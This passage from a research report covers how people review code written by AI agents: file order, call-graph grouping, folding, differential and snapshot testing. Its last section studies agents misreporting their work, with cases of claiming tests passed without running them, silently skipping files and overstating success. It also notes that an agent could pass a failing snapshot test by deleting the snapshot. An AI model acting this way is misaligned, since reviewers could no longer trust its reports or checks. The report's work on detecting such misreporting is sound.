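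Rahman and colleagues counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a bug-fixing commit that touched the file. They identified these commits by words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash" in the commit messages. Such a commit might fix a much older fault, or meet a requirement that nobody had thought of at the time of the review. The rates also cover only files that a later pull request changed, so 56.7% is not the chance that an average file contains a bug.

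The rise from 56.7% to 61.5% does not show that file order caused bugs. Paths begin with folder names, so a file's position depends partly on what the file does, and some kinds of file are more prone to bugs than others. Rahman and colleagues did not adjust for file complexity or for how often developers change each file. Comparing positions 1 and 30 also partly compares pull requests of different sizes, because only large ones have a thirtieth file. In the same data, the bug rate was 35.1% for pull requests with ten files and above 59% for those with more than 20. Many reviewers will also have read the files in some other order. Fregnan's experiment avoids these problems because it randomized which file came first.

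In the project histories, each additional file in a pull request also lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. This compounds, so ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. Part of the effect may be arithmetic, because a reviewer who always writes three comments will leave more files without one when there are more files. Reviewers may also have read files they didn't comment on.

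Comments don't show that a file is safe either. After allowing for size, files later counted as buggy had 17% higher odds of having received a comment. The most likely explanation is that difficult code attracts both comments and bugs.

### What reviewers do instead of reading alphabetically

*Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers about file order. Alphabetical order was the most commonly used (42.4%), but only 10.2% of those who rated it thought it optimal, while 53.9% thought it suboptimal and the rest were neutral. Its defenders liked always knowing where to find a file.

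The critics described fatigue and lost context. One wrote, "By the time I reach the bottom, I'm tired." Another described writing comments that a later file made irrelevant. About 41% rearranged the files in their heads or used another tool to get the order they wanted.

Only about 8% of survey respondents said "yes" when asked whether file order had ever affected their ability to detect bugs, and the share was similar among those who followed alphabetical order and those who didn't. According to the abstract, 63.9% were concerned that the default order might make them miss bugs, but most of that 63.9% answered "maybe", so the figure is weaker than it sounds. Self-reports are also a poor way to measure an effect of position, given how few of Fregnan's participants noticed one.

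Reviewers also depart from the default order when they comment on real pull requests. Bouraffa, Brandt and colleagues (2025), in *Not One to Rule Them All*, reconstructed the order of first-round comments in 23,241 pull requests and found that 44.6% of the pull requests had comments out of alphabetical order. Of these, 20.6% went from the largest diff to the smallest. Some of those matches are probably accidental, because most involved few files, and two or three comments can easily fall into that order by chance.

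As the number of files with comments grew, the order in which reviewers commented on them moved closer to alphabetical. Bouraffa and colleagues suggest that reviewers rely more on the default order in larger reviews. If so, they depend on it most when fatigue and lost context are likely to be worst. Reviewers who didn't follow alphabetical order commented on a slightly larger share of the files (42.1% on average, against 39.0%), but this may be because more careful reviewers are more likely to choose their own order.

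### Choosing a better order

The simplest alternative is to put the largest diffs first. Bagirov and colleagues found that this order placed the files needing the most review effort nearer the top than alphabetical order did. Sorting by size requires no code analysis, and reviewers can easily see why a file comes first. But it would do badly if the agent had changed `>=` to `>` in the delivery function without moving anything, because a one-character edit would put the file at or near the bottom of the list.

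When Rahman and colleagues asked developers how they would like files ordered, only 20 mentioned size, while 489 wanted them sorted by dependency, 452 wanted related files grouped, and 405 wanted the most critical changes first. Sorting by dependency might put the function that first receives customers' orders at the top, followed by the functions it calls and then the tests.

Sorting by dependency mainly addresses lost context, so it should help most with defects that only show when a reviewer compares two places. Some indirect evidence comes from an experiment by Baum and colleagues, which Fregnan and colleagues describe. Reviewers with greater working memory capacity were better at finding defects spread across several places, but capacity made little difference for other defects. Putting the two places next to each other leaves reviewers with less to remember.

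Few studies that changed the order of files have counted the defects reviewers found. Bouraffa and colleagues summarise one by Spadini and colleagues, in which 93 developers did more than 150 reviews. Reviewers who read the tests first found a larger proportion of the defects in the tests than those who read the main code first, and the same proportion of the defects in the main code. This suggests that showing a file first helps reviewers find the defects in it, at least when the file contains tests.

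Bouraffa and colleagues also describe a trial by Olewicki and colleagues, who used a model to predict which files would need comments or revisions and put those first. The 29 reviewers wrote 23% more comments than with alphabetical order, and their comments were more often on files that needed them. This is encouraging, but more comments do not necessarily mean more defects caught. As with any risk score, a poor prediction can also direct reviewers to the wrong files first.

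### Splitting mixed changes

Reordering files helps less when a pull request mixes unrelated work. The delivery function is a small example, because the author moved it to tidy the code and also changed the threshold for free delivery. If the author had put the move in one commit and the new threshold in the next, the second diff would have contained only the altered line.

Software can propose how to split a change into two commits by task, using dependency tracing, clustering of related edits or a language model. *D-Diff* (Muto, Ueno and Hayashi, 2026) points out that projects differ in what they count as one task, so someone still has to check the proposal and move edits from one commit to the other. Most tools show only one commit's diff at a time, so the developer has to remember the other.

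The D-Diff tool shows three versions of a file side by side: before both commits, between them, and after both. The left and middle versions differ by the first commit, and the middle and right versions differ by the second. When the developer edits the middle version, both diffs change. For example, copying a new line from the right version into the middle one moves that line from the second commit to the first.

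In a study with eight participants, the median time to adjust a boundary was 230 seconds with D-Diff and 530 seconds with a common code editor. Accuracy did not differ significantly, though eight people are too few to rule out a difference. D-Diff handles only two consecutive commits to the same file, and the participants were preparing changes for review rather than looking for defects.

Splitting also relies on the author knowing what the change contains. If an agent dropped the equals sign by accident, it would have no reason to put that edit in a separate commit. The defect would then be in a commit described as a move, which a reviewer might only skim. Even when the split is correct, a defect in how two parts fit together is harder to see if the reviewer reads them on different days.

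### Grouping changes by which function calls which

*CG-Diff* (Gyawali, Hayatpur and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a call graph, a map of which functions call which others, to replace the list of files with groups of connected functions. In its example, a pull request changes seven functions, A to G. The tool first draws the calls between them, which link A, B, C and D into one cluster and E and F into another, and leave G on its own.

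It then looks for starting points, meaning functions that no other changed function calls. Here they are A, D, E and G. From each one, the tool follows the calls forward and collects every changed function it reaches:

| Starting point | Functions shown together |
|---|---|
| A | A, B, C |
| D | D, C |
| E | E, F |
| G | G |

C appears twice because it is reachable from both A and D. Each group becomes one continuous page of code, with the name of the source file above each function. The groups with the most changed lines come first. Edits outside any function, such as a changed setting at the top of a file, go with the function that refers to them most often.

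Whether this is useful depends on how often changed functions call each other. Gyawali and colleagues examined 7,490 pull requests from popular Python projects and found that in 39.6%, calls linked at least half the functions changed. In the median pull request, calls linked only 30% of the changed functions, which means many changes would split into small, unconnected groups.

They also inspected 15 well-connected pull requests by hand and found 110 calls where, in the first author's judgement, a reviewer had to read the called function to understand the caller. In 58 of these, the two functions were in different files, so a file-by-file display would have separated them.

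Seven developers then each reviewed one pull request on GitHub and another in CG-Diff, with 25 minutes for each. Several used the groups as an overview before reading any code, and one called them a "table of contents". In CG-Diff, they could click on a call to see the function it called. On GitHub, they often resorted to the browser's search box, and one participant gave up looking for a function.

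The participants also ran into problems:

- One could not tell whether repeated code was a fault in the pull request or the tool showing the same function twice. This matters for agents' work, where duplicate functions are a real defect, as in the Haiven project.
- Another felt that some changes were missing from the groups. The tool did include code outside functions, but its place was not obvious.
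- Two began with the familiar list of files and only later worked out how the groups related to it.

If a reviewer marks C as read while looking at A's group, the tool also marks it as read in D's group. This could discourage the reviewer from checking C again, even though C might work correctly for A and wrongly for D. The method, at least as Gyawali and colleagues describe it, would also leave out two changed functions that call each other if no other changed function calls them, because neither is a starting point for a group.

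None of this shows that people catch more defects with CG-Diff. Gyawali and colleagues told participants that the study was about how people understand a pull request, not how many problems they find. All seven participants were also new to the projects, and someone who already knows where everything is would probably gain less.

### What folding saves and what it hides

The best evidence on how folding, or collapsing, part of a display affects reviewers comes from *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025). Meta's tool, MetaMateCR, reads a reviewer's comment and writes a code edit to address it. The edit appears below the comment, and the change's author can accept it with a click. Before releasing the tool widely, Meta ran two randomised trials in late 2024, each comparing the tool with no AI suggestions. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the edits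 in both trials.

| Change compared with no AI suggestions | Suggestions open for reviewers | Suggestions folded for reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Time a change spent in review | +5.5% | +0.42% |
| Time reviewers spent viewing a change | +6.7% | +1.24% |
| Total time from submission to closing | +3.0% | +0.26% |

With the suggestions open, the increases in review time and viewing time were statistically significant. Reviewers said they felt obliged to check the AI's edits before approving the change, although the tool was meant to help authors. In the second trial, authors still saw the suggestions, but reviewers had to click to open them. None of the increases was significant in that trial, and authors accepted the suggestions about as often as before (10.5% of the comments that called for an edit, against 10.7%).

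Both trials measured time and did not count defects. The extra 6.7% of time may have been wasted, or it may have helped reviewers catch some bad edits that they later missed when the suggestions were folded. Maddila and colleagues treat the slowdown as harm, which is reasonable in their case because the change's author was still responsible for reading and accepting the edit, and the tool normally showed only edits that had passed automated checks. If an agent wrote the original change and also decides whether to accept the suggestion, folding it for the reviewer may mean that no person reads it.

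An invented example shows when folding is worthwhile. Suppose a reviewer looks closely at 60% of the defects in a pull request when every file is open. Folding some of the files leaves more time for the others, so the reviewer now looks at 75% of the defects in open files but only 10% of those in folded ones. If a share q of all defects is in the folded files, the reviewer looks at

0.75 × (1 − q) + 0.10 × q = 0.75 − 0.65q

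of the defects. If the folded files contain 5% of the defects, this comes to about 72%, and folding helps. If they contain 40%, it comes to 49%, and folding does harm. The break-even point is about 23%. A folding rule therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it does have to fold files with few defects in them, and the number of lines it hides is a poor guide to this.

The common rule of folding very large files looks doubtful by this standard. Some of the developers whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed complained about it, and Bagirov and colleagues found that files with large diffs tend to need more review. A tool could easily put such a file at the top of the list because it is important and then fold it because it is long.

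One developer in the survey used a tool that could hide tests, styles and documentation to make the core logic easier to see. This saves time if the tests are routine. But an agent might change the free-delivery threshold by mistake and then edit the test for an order of exactly 50 to check for a delivery charge. The test would pass, and a reviewer who left the test file folded would miss the one edit that would have made them suspicious.

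A tool can reduce this risk by showing how much it has folded and whether anyone has opened it. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman and colleagues propose marking each file as opened, commented on or untouched, and warning reviewers when their comments are concentrated in a few files, but they did not test these features. A reviewer can open a file and still scroll past the defect, so an "opened" mark is less informative than an "untouched" mark, which identifies files whose changes the reviewer is about to approve without having seen them in the tool.

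## Comparing what the old and new versions do when run

A reviewer reading a text diff still has to work out what the code will do, however well the tool arranges the diff. Differential testing instead runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and shows only the inputs on which the results differ. This can expose a defect outside the changed lines, such as a caller that now receives pence instead of pounds.

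### A tidy-up that breaks refunds

Suppose a billing function applies a minimum charge of £5, and an agent shortens it while tidying the code:

```
 def amount_due(total):
-    if 0 <= total < 5:
-        return 5
-    return total
+    return max(total, 5)
```

The new line returns the total or 5, whichever is larger. For ordinary invoices, it gives the same result as the old condition more simply. But the system records refunds as negative totals, which the old condition left unchanged and the new line replaces with 5.

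| Input | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice for £120 | £120 | £120 |
| Invoice for £5 | £5 | £5 |
| Invoice for £3 | £5 | £5 |
| Refund of £20 | −£20 | £5 |

A customer who should get £20 back now gets a bill for £5. The comparison hides the first three rows and shows only the last, which a reviewer can recognise as wrong without reading any code. Catching the defect then depends mostly on whether someone included a refund among the inputs.

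Language models make mistakes of this kind. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, had six models simplify or speed up short Python programs, then ran each rewrite and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs. Of the 3,538 rewrites they could compare, 933 gave a different output at least once. The rate ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 35% for the worst model. The models were older and had one attempt with no chance to run the code, so these rates are a poor guide to current agents. But the study also shows that a fixed set of tests can miss many faults, since 202 of the 933 faulty rewrites (about 22%) passed all the tests that came with the programs.

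### Choosing inputs that reach the change

Inputs can come from records of real use, a random generator, or a language model that has read the diff. If a share p of possible inputs would reveal a difference, n inputs picked at random will all miss it with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one invoice in 200 is a refund, a random sample of 100 invoices has a 61% chance of containing none. With 1,000 invoices, the chance falls below 1%. But if the old and new versions differ only in a case that occurs once in 10,000 invoices, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 90% of the time. The reviewer will then see "no differences", as they would for a harmless change.

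Choosing inputs deliberately is much more efficient. The deleted condition mentions 0 and 5, so a tester might try 0, 5 and a value just below each. The value just below 0 is negative, so it exposes the fault.

In a large program, changed code can be hard to run at all. In *DiffTestGen*, Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026) address this by tracing calls backwards from a changed function to one that outside users can call. They give a language model this route and ask it to write tests. After each round, they tell the model which changed lines no test has run yet.

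Hu and colleagues built DiffTestGen on an earlier test-writing tool, Testora. On 439 pull requests from four Python libraries, DiffTestGen exposed a difference in behavior between the old and new versions in 350, while Testora did so in 251 with the same language model. When Testora wrote more than four times as many tests as DiffTestGen, its total rose only to 277. In one pull request, which added a single line to the machine-learning library Keras, all of Testora's tests crashed before they reached that line.

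Running every changed line is still not enough. An invoice for £120 runs the whole of the new `amount_due` function and reveals nothing.

### Removing random variation

Two runs can differ because of the time of day, a random number or the order in which a program lists its results. Hu and colleagues therefore remove incidental details such as timestamps, run each test again on both versions, and discard any test whose result varies.

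These precautions can also hide defects. A tool that removes every date from an invoice will miss a wrong due date. Discarding unstable tests will hide a defect that makes a previously stable result vary. Where possible, it is better to run both versions with the same fixed clock and random seed.

A tool that compares numerical results needs a tolerance, a size below which it ignores differences. *Testora* (Pradel, 2025) gives two examples from SciPy, a scientific computing library. One pull request improved a function's precision and changed its result from 3.4076059644443806 to 3.40760596444438. Another was supposed to leave results unchanged but changed an entropy calculation from 2.3588 to 2.5285, and the developers merged it without noticing. Almost any sensible tolerance would ignore the first change and flag the second.

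Small differences matter more in bills. Suppose a new version rounds amounts down to the penny instead of to the nearest penny. No invoice changes by more than 1p, so a comparison that ignores differences of up to 1p would miss every change. If half of a million invoices are each a penny short, the company loses £5,000. Comparing the grand totals as well would reveal the error.

The comparison also depends on what the tool records. *Revealing Regressions* (2026) describes options ranging from a copy of everything in memory to checks on a few selected values. If a billing test records only the printed invoice, it will not show that the program now writes the wrong amount to the accounts.

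### Stored outputs and screenshots

Many projects save the old version's output as a snapshot and test later runs by comparing their output with it. When the outputs differ, the test fails and shows the difference. The developer then either fixes the code or accepts the new output as the new snapshot, often with a single command.

Snapshot tests catch some faults that other tests miss. In *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing*, Fujita, Tomizawa and colleagues (2026) planted small faults in 51 JavaScript projects. The median project's tests detected 28.8% of the faults without snapshot tests and 36.5% with them.

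The weak point comes when developers have to approve new outputs. Fujita and colleagues surveyed 60 developers, of whom 17 found snapshot results hard to review, 13 complained of false alarms, and 10 said it was easy to overlook a problem or update a snapshot by accident. Renaming one style on a web page can make every snapshot that contains it fail. One developer wrote that large snapshots end up being "ignored or updated without thought".

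Suppose the agent that tidied the billing function also reworded the footer of every invoice. All 400 stored invoices now differ from their snapshots, 398 of them only in the footer. The other two are refunds that have turned into charges. If someone approves all 400 at once, the two mistaken charges become the expected output, and the tests will fail when somebody fixes the defect. A tool that grouped identical differences would make the two refunds much easier to spot.

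A missing snapshot is also a warning sign. In Jest, the testing framework these projects use, a test with no stored snapshot saves the current output without checking it. An agent could therefore make a failing test pass by deleting the old snapshot.

Screenshot comparison tools apply the same idea to what users see. *What Are Developers Actually Discussing When Visual Regression Tests Fail?* (2026) explains that such a tool opens the interface in a controlled browser and captures a baseline image. After the change, it captures a second image, compares the two and highlights the differences. It may compare individual pixels or use a method closer to human perception.

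According to *Beyond Pixel Diffs* (2026), a pixel comparison cannot distinguish a serious error from a trivial layout shift, so a person usually has to judge every flagged difference. Some differences are unrelated to the change under review. *XBIDetective* (2025), which describes a tool for comparing how browsers display pages, reports that cookie notices and other pop-ups caused false alarms because they appeared inconsistently.

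Raising the tolerance of a screenshot comparison reduces false alarms but can hide important changes. On a page of a million pixels, a missing minus sign in front of a refund might change only 20. *Visual Testing of GUIs by Abstraction* (Kraus, Rößler and Sulzmann, 2020) proposes comparing the structure of the interface instead, so that the tool can ignore changes that don't matter to users.

### Comparing public interfaces

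When one program relies on another's code, a tool can detect some incompatible changes without running either program. It lists the functions that the old and new versions offer to outside users, along with the types of data those functions accept and return, then flags removals and changes that would break existing callers. *Roseau* (2025) does this for Java libraries.

Comparing interfaces is a quick way to check a library update, which a text diff may show as a single changed line. But it would find no difference between the old and new versions of `amount_due`, because both accept a number and return a number. *Has My Release Disobeyed Semantic Versioning?* (2022) describes the same problem in earlier checkers, which miss internal changes that cause wrong outputs or crashes.

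The gap is probably large. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) cites Kong and colleagues' study of packages on npm, the main distribution service for JavaScript code. Changes in behaviour made up 68.1% of the breaking changes that the packages' maintainers had marked.

### Deciding whether a difference was intended

Most changes are supposed to alter behaviour, so many of the differences a comparison finds will be intended. Pradel examined 164 differences found in real pull requests and judged that the developers had intended 139 of them. Differences are easiest to judge in a tidy-up, which should not change behaviour. For other changes, the reviewer needs to know what the author was trying to do.

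Testora, Pradel's tool, gives a language model the pull request's title, description and discussion, together with a test and its two outputs. It asks the model five questions:

- Is the difference noteworthy, or only a matter of formatting or wording?
- Is it likely to be random?
- Does the test use only functions meant for outside users?
- Are its inputs valid?
- Does the new output match what the developer intended?

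Testora issues a warning only if all five answers indicate a real, unintended change. About 55% of its warnings were correct, and it flagged about 67% of the unintended differences. The 164 differences included 25 unintended ones, so Testora issued roughly 17 correct warnings and 14 false ones.

Over about six months, Pradel ran Testora on batches of recent pull requests from four Python libraries. Testora found 19 that had broken something, and the projects' own tests had missed all of them. Pradel reported the 13 faults that were still present, and developers confirmed 11. Testora also found 11 pull requests that had accidentally fixed a bug, so the old output isn't always the correct one.

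*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes "catching" tests, which pass on the old version and fail on the new one. A language model infers the purpose of a change and lists mistakes that might be made in attempting it. The system plants each mistake in the old code and writes a test that detects it. It then runs the tests on the real change, and Meta leaves the final decision to engineers. For a refund defect, the model might list the possibility that a simplification could mishandle negative amounts, and the resulting test would fail on the new `amount_due`.

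This method generated tests for 617 changes, and 49 of those changes (7.9%) had a failing test. Tests written without knowledge of the change failed for 1.6% to 3.6% of changes. Most of the failures were false alarms, often because a test depended on an internal detail, such as the order of items in a list. Rules and AI judges removed many of the false alarms, and people chose which of the remaining failures to raise with engineers.

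The engineers first saw a plain question instead of test code. For example, they might read that an expression used to be true and is now false, and be asked whether they expected this. In September and October 2025, the team contacted engineers about 41 suspected defects. The engineers confirmed eight, and Becker and colleagues concluded that four of these would have caused serious failures. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most, which makes a success rate of one in five easier to tolerate. But the trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether ordinary review would have caught some of the eight, and nobody counted the defects that the tests missed.

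Teams discard a catching test once they have dealt with the change, so it needs no maintenance. Meta (2026) presents this as an advantage now that agents produce code so quickly.

### Faults that both versions share

Comparing the old and new versions doesn't reveal an error that both share. This happens most easily when a change does less than its author intended. For example, a developer changed Marshmallow, a Python library for checking and converting data, to accept web-style addresses for local files. The new version accepted addresses beginning with `file://` but still rejected those beginning with `FILE://`. The old version had rejected both, so the capitalised form produced no difference.

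*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) found this bug by checking whether the old and new versions differed as intended. The tool uses a language model to turn the description of a change into assertions, statements a computer can test. Here the assertion was that the old version should reject the address and the new one should accept it. The first assertions covered only lower-case addresses. When the tool broadened them to include capitals, the new version failed.

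Le-Cong and colleagues tried PatchGuru and Testora on the same 400 pull requests, each of which changed one function. The table sets their results beside those of the other trials:

| Tool | What it checked | Warnings | Real problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuru | 400 pull requests | 39 | 24 | 15 |
| Testora | The same 400 | About 22 | 7 | About 15 |
| DiffTestGen with Testora's five questions | 70 pull requests where only DiffTestGen had found a difference | 7 | 5 | 2 |
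| Meta's catching tests | Changes that Meta's software rated as high-risk | 41 | 8 | 33 |

Only the first two rows are directly comparable. PatchGuru found more problems with about the same number of false alarms, although seven of its 24 problems were errors in documentation. Meta's 41 warnings had already passed several filters, including review by a person, so the last row makes its raw tests look much more reliable than they were.

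PatchGuru's assertions are only as reliable as the text they are based on. If an agent misunderstands a request and repeats the mistake in the pull request's description, an assertion based on that description may pass even though the code is wrong. PatchGuru also reads any linked issue (the original bug report or request), which gives some protection. In the Marshmallow case, the pull request's description left out which addresses the library should accept, but the issue included that detail.

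## What agents leave out or misstate when they describe their own work

A pull request description that repeats an agent's misunderstanding can mislead a reviewer as easily as it misleads a tool like PatchGuru. The agent's self-report, including the description, can also leave things out, claim things that never happened, or exaggerate a true result.

Omission is the hardest of these to see from the text alone. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave Grok-4.6 a set of files to review in each of 100 runs. In 54 runs, it left at least one file unopened and reported its findings without saying so.

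An unsupported claim is a statement that none of the agent's actions support. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a session in which the agent's final message included "All tests pass." The log contained twelve actions, and the only commands among them were text searches. The agent had searched the test files but never run them.

An overstatement claims more than a true result supports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rebuilt a plugin for the coding tool OpenCode and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The plugin did start in 19 milliseconds, but the test did not involve OpenCode's actual services. The agent told the user that the plugin should "start normally", and it hung on the user's next attempt.

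In the catch-rate formula, an omission lowers the chance that the reviewer is shown the defect. Unsupported and overstated claims can do harm even when the defect is visible, because a reviewer who has read that the tests pass has less reason to look for it.

### How much of the log a self-report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured omission in 5,851 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers chose to contribute to. About 83% of the sessions used Claude Code. Each session can leave three records:

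- the stated plan, which is what the agent wrote that it would do, either in prose or in a task list
- the action log, which the agent does not write
- the self-report, here meaning only the agent's last message to the user.

A language model first split each self-report into separate claims. Simple rules then matched a claim to the log if it named a file or command, and the model tried to place the rest. Each claim could match at most one action. The measure is

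omission = 1 − (logged actions that some claim refers to) / (all logged actions)

Mean omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions with the necessary records, so the average self-report referred to about one action in eleven.

Much of this omission follows from the length of the self-reports. The median session had 59 actions, and the median self-report had four claims. Four claims can match at most four actions, so the omission score for such a session is at least 1 − 4/59 = 0.93. The median score was 0.949, which is what a 59-action session would score if three of its four claims matched an action. The mean is lower because some sessions had short logs, and their self-reports covered a larger share of the actions. A score of zero would require a self-report as long as the log, and reviewers wouldn't want to read one that long.

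The rule of one action per claim also penalises good summaries. "I updated all twelve callers" may accurately describe twelve edits, but the formula counts only one.

A more serious problem for reviewers is that the formula gives trivial and important actions equal weight. In the Haiven run, the reviewer needed to know that Codex had apparently removed files the tests depended on, but not how it found the project's instructions. Across all the sessions, 1,148 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Leaving out one of these raises the score as much as leaving out a file search. A high score therefore shows that a self-report is a poor substitute for the log, but not that it omits anything important.

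Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how much of the log someone could reconstruct from the self-report. They gave a model only the self-report and asked it to list the types of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running a command. They then compared the number of each type with the log. The mean F1 score, which combines how much of the list was right with how much of the log it covered, was 0.202 out of 1.

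This score also depends heavily on length. A model that correctly infers four of 59 actions and adds no incorrect ones scores 2 × 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.13, close to the median of 0.143. Even a perfect score would show only how many actions of each type took place, not which files the agent edited or what its commands did.

Agents' reports on their own work normally left things out, whether or not the work needed repair. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's lines than in other sessions. The paper's abstract says omission did not depend on this, which is slightly too strong, but the difference is too small to help a reviewer decide which sessions to examine.

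The study's attempt to count unsupported claims failed. The model that placed the difficult claims also judged whether the log supported them. To validate its judgments, the researchers judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. The model had accepted 66 of them, and the researchers accepted 36. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model had accepted a claim that the researchers did not. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.185.

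Overall, the checks rated 35.3% of claims as unsupported, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly draw no conclusion from that figure. The same lenient model helped to match claims to actions for the omission score, so the true omission score is probably a little higher than reported. The failure also shows why a second model needs to be tested against people's judgements before anyone uses it to check an agent's self-report.

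### Drift toward the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. In the sessions with a usable plan, they abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps. This can be reasonable, since an agent may learn something from the code that makes a step unnecessary. Departing from the plan also did not predict whether a developer later had to correct the work. But it is a problem for the reviewer if the agent's self-report describes the plan instead of what happened.

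To test for this, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, log and self-report to sequences of action types. They compared the sequences using the longest common subsequence (LCS), the same idea that underlies a line diff:

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

drift = [LCS(self-report, plan) − LCS(self-report, log)] / length of self-report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file twice but never runs the tests. Its self-report mentions an edit and a test run. Two of the three planned steps occur in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33. The self-report shares two steps with the plan and one with the log, so drift is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. A positive drift score means the self-report is closer to the plan than to the log.

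In 38.7% of 2,327 sessions, the agent's self-report resembled its plan more than the log, which gives a positive drift score. The median score was zero. Drift tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. The median was negative when agents followed their plans exactly, but when they departed furthest, self-reports were usually closer to the abandoned plan than to the log.

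Part of this pattern results from how drift is measured. Drift can be above zero only when the agent departs from the plan, because if the log contains every planned step in order, anything the self-report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found almost the same relationship after controlling for the lengths of the three sequences, but this doesn't remove the constraint. The correlation therefore probably exaggerates how strongly agents fall back on their plans.

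*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a plausible way for agents to misstate their work. A model writes a progress message from its current context, which may include checklists, earlier messages and summaries of previous attempts. If some of that material is out of date, the message can match the context and still be false about the code. For example, if an agent wrote "run the tests" in its plan, those words are still in its context at the end, whether or not it ran them.

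### False and overstated claims in real sessions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), Tang, Chen and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too early.

That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but the overall rate of such episodes fell, so false self-reports did not necessarily become more common. The increase in share was not statistically significant within code editors or command-line tools taken separately. Some of it may have come from command-line sessions becoming more common in the data, since misreporting made up 26.66% of the episodes in those sessions and 20.36% in editors.

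*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,623 failures that people had described on Reddit and found that 10.3% involved an agent misreporting what it had done. When 73 experienced users rated different kinds of failure, misreporting was among those they considered both serious and hard to notice. Complaints undercount the problem because users who never discover a false claim don't complain about it.

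Yang and colleagues looked more closely at what the false claims were about. They started with cases from Tang and colleagues in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of these claims, some of them in more than one category:

| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "Done", when the work had gone to the wrong repository |
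| Misreported observations | 13.3% | A to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14, when it had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One audio function was causing the silence, when no test had isolated the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Production was "deployed and healthy", when the health check was for an older version |

The first and last examples show why these claims are hard to catch. In the first, the agent had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and pushed a branch before writing "Done". But it had pushed to the main project, while the pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. In the deployment case, the service was healthy but still running the old code. In both cases, a reviewer who asked for evidence would have received some, and would have had to notice that it didn't show whether the pull request had been updated or the new code was running.

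Overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the ones users object to. A user who tries a feature and finds it broken is likely to object, but a wrong explanation of why something broke may never come up again.

Yang and colleagues estimated how common false claims are by annotating one self-report from each session in a separate random sample from SWE-chat. Of 435 self-reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the records contradicted or that went beyond what they established. The annotators did not count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had not tested it. They found one unfaithful claim in 62 self-reports, two in 43, and three or more in 57. They could not settle some claims from the surviving records, so the true share could be higher.

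This study and the omission study both use SWE-chat, which also supplied more than a quarter of the sessions that Tang and colleagues examined. The three studies make different measurements of overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies. SWE-chat contains public projects whose developers opted in to logging, so it may not represent private company work.

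In cases that began with a user challenging an agent's false claim, resolving the problem took a median of three further messages from the user and 5.57 minutes of recorded agent activity. The means were higher, at 4.3 messages and 12.71 minutes, because a few cases took much longer.

### Detecting unfaithful claims automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check self-reports for the problems in the table above. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the log and the earlier conversation, and returns a verdict with the evidence. For the baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same records and simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

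They tested both on 2,356 claims that the annotators had been able to settle. The published rates imply that about 480 of these, or a fifth, were unfaithful:

| | Unfaithful claims found | Faithful claims wrongly flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | About 420 (87.0%) | About 40 | 90.9% |
| Baseline | About 290 (59.7%) | About 80 | 78.8% |

In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code loaded more only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this and the baseline did not. FaithDetector also wrongly flagged a claim that an installation command had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked that the file existed. The annotators had accepted the claim because the command normally creates that file.

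The comparison somewhat favors FaithDetector, because its instructions reflected the researchers' own idea of an unfaithful claim and the baseline had no such guidance. Even so, its verdicts agree with the annotations at a kappa of about 0.86, far above the 0.185 of the checker that failed in the omission study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because that checker used a smaller model and handled only the claims that simple rules could not classify. But they show that the quality of automated checking varies widely with the model, the instructions and the claims.

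### Overclaiming on tasks the agent could have finished

In real sessions, an agent may misreport its work because a tool broke or the request was unclear. Smyth and colleagues built OverclaimBench to test how agents describe their work when the task is long but feasible. It has five file-review tasks: planning a software team's work from its backlog, vetting mathematical proofs, auditing a billing service for security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready to release. All the files for a task fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The prompt asks the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

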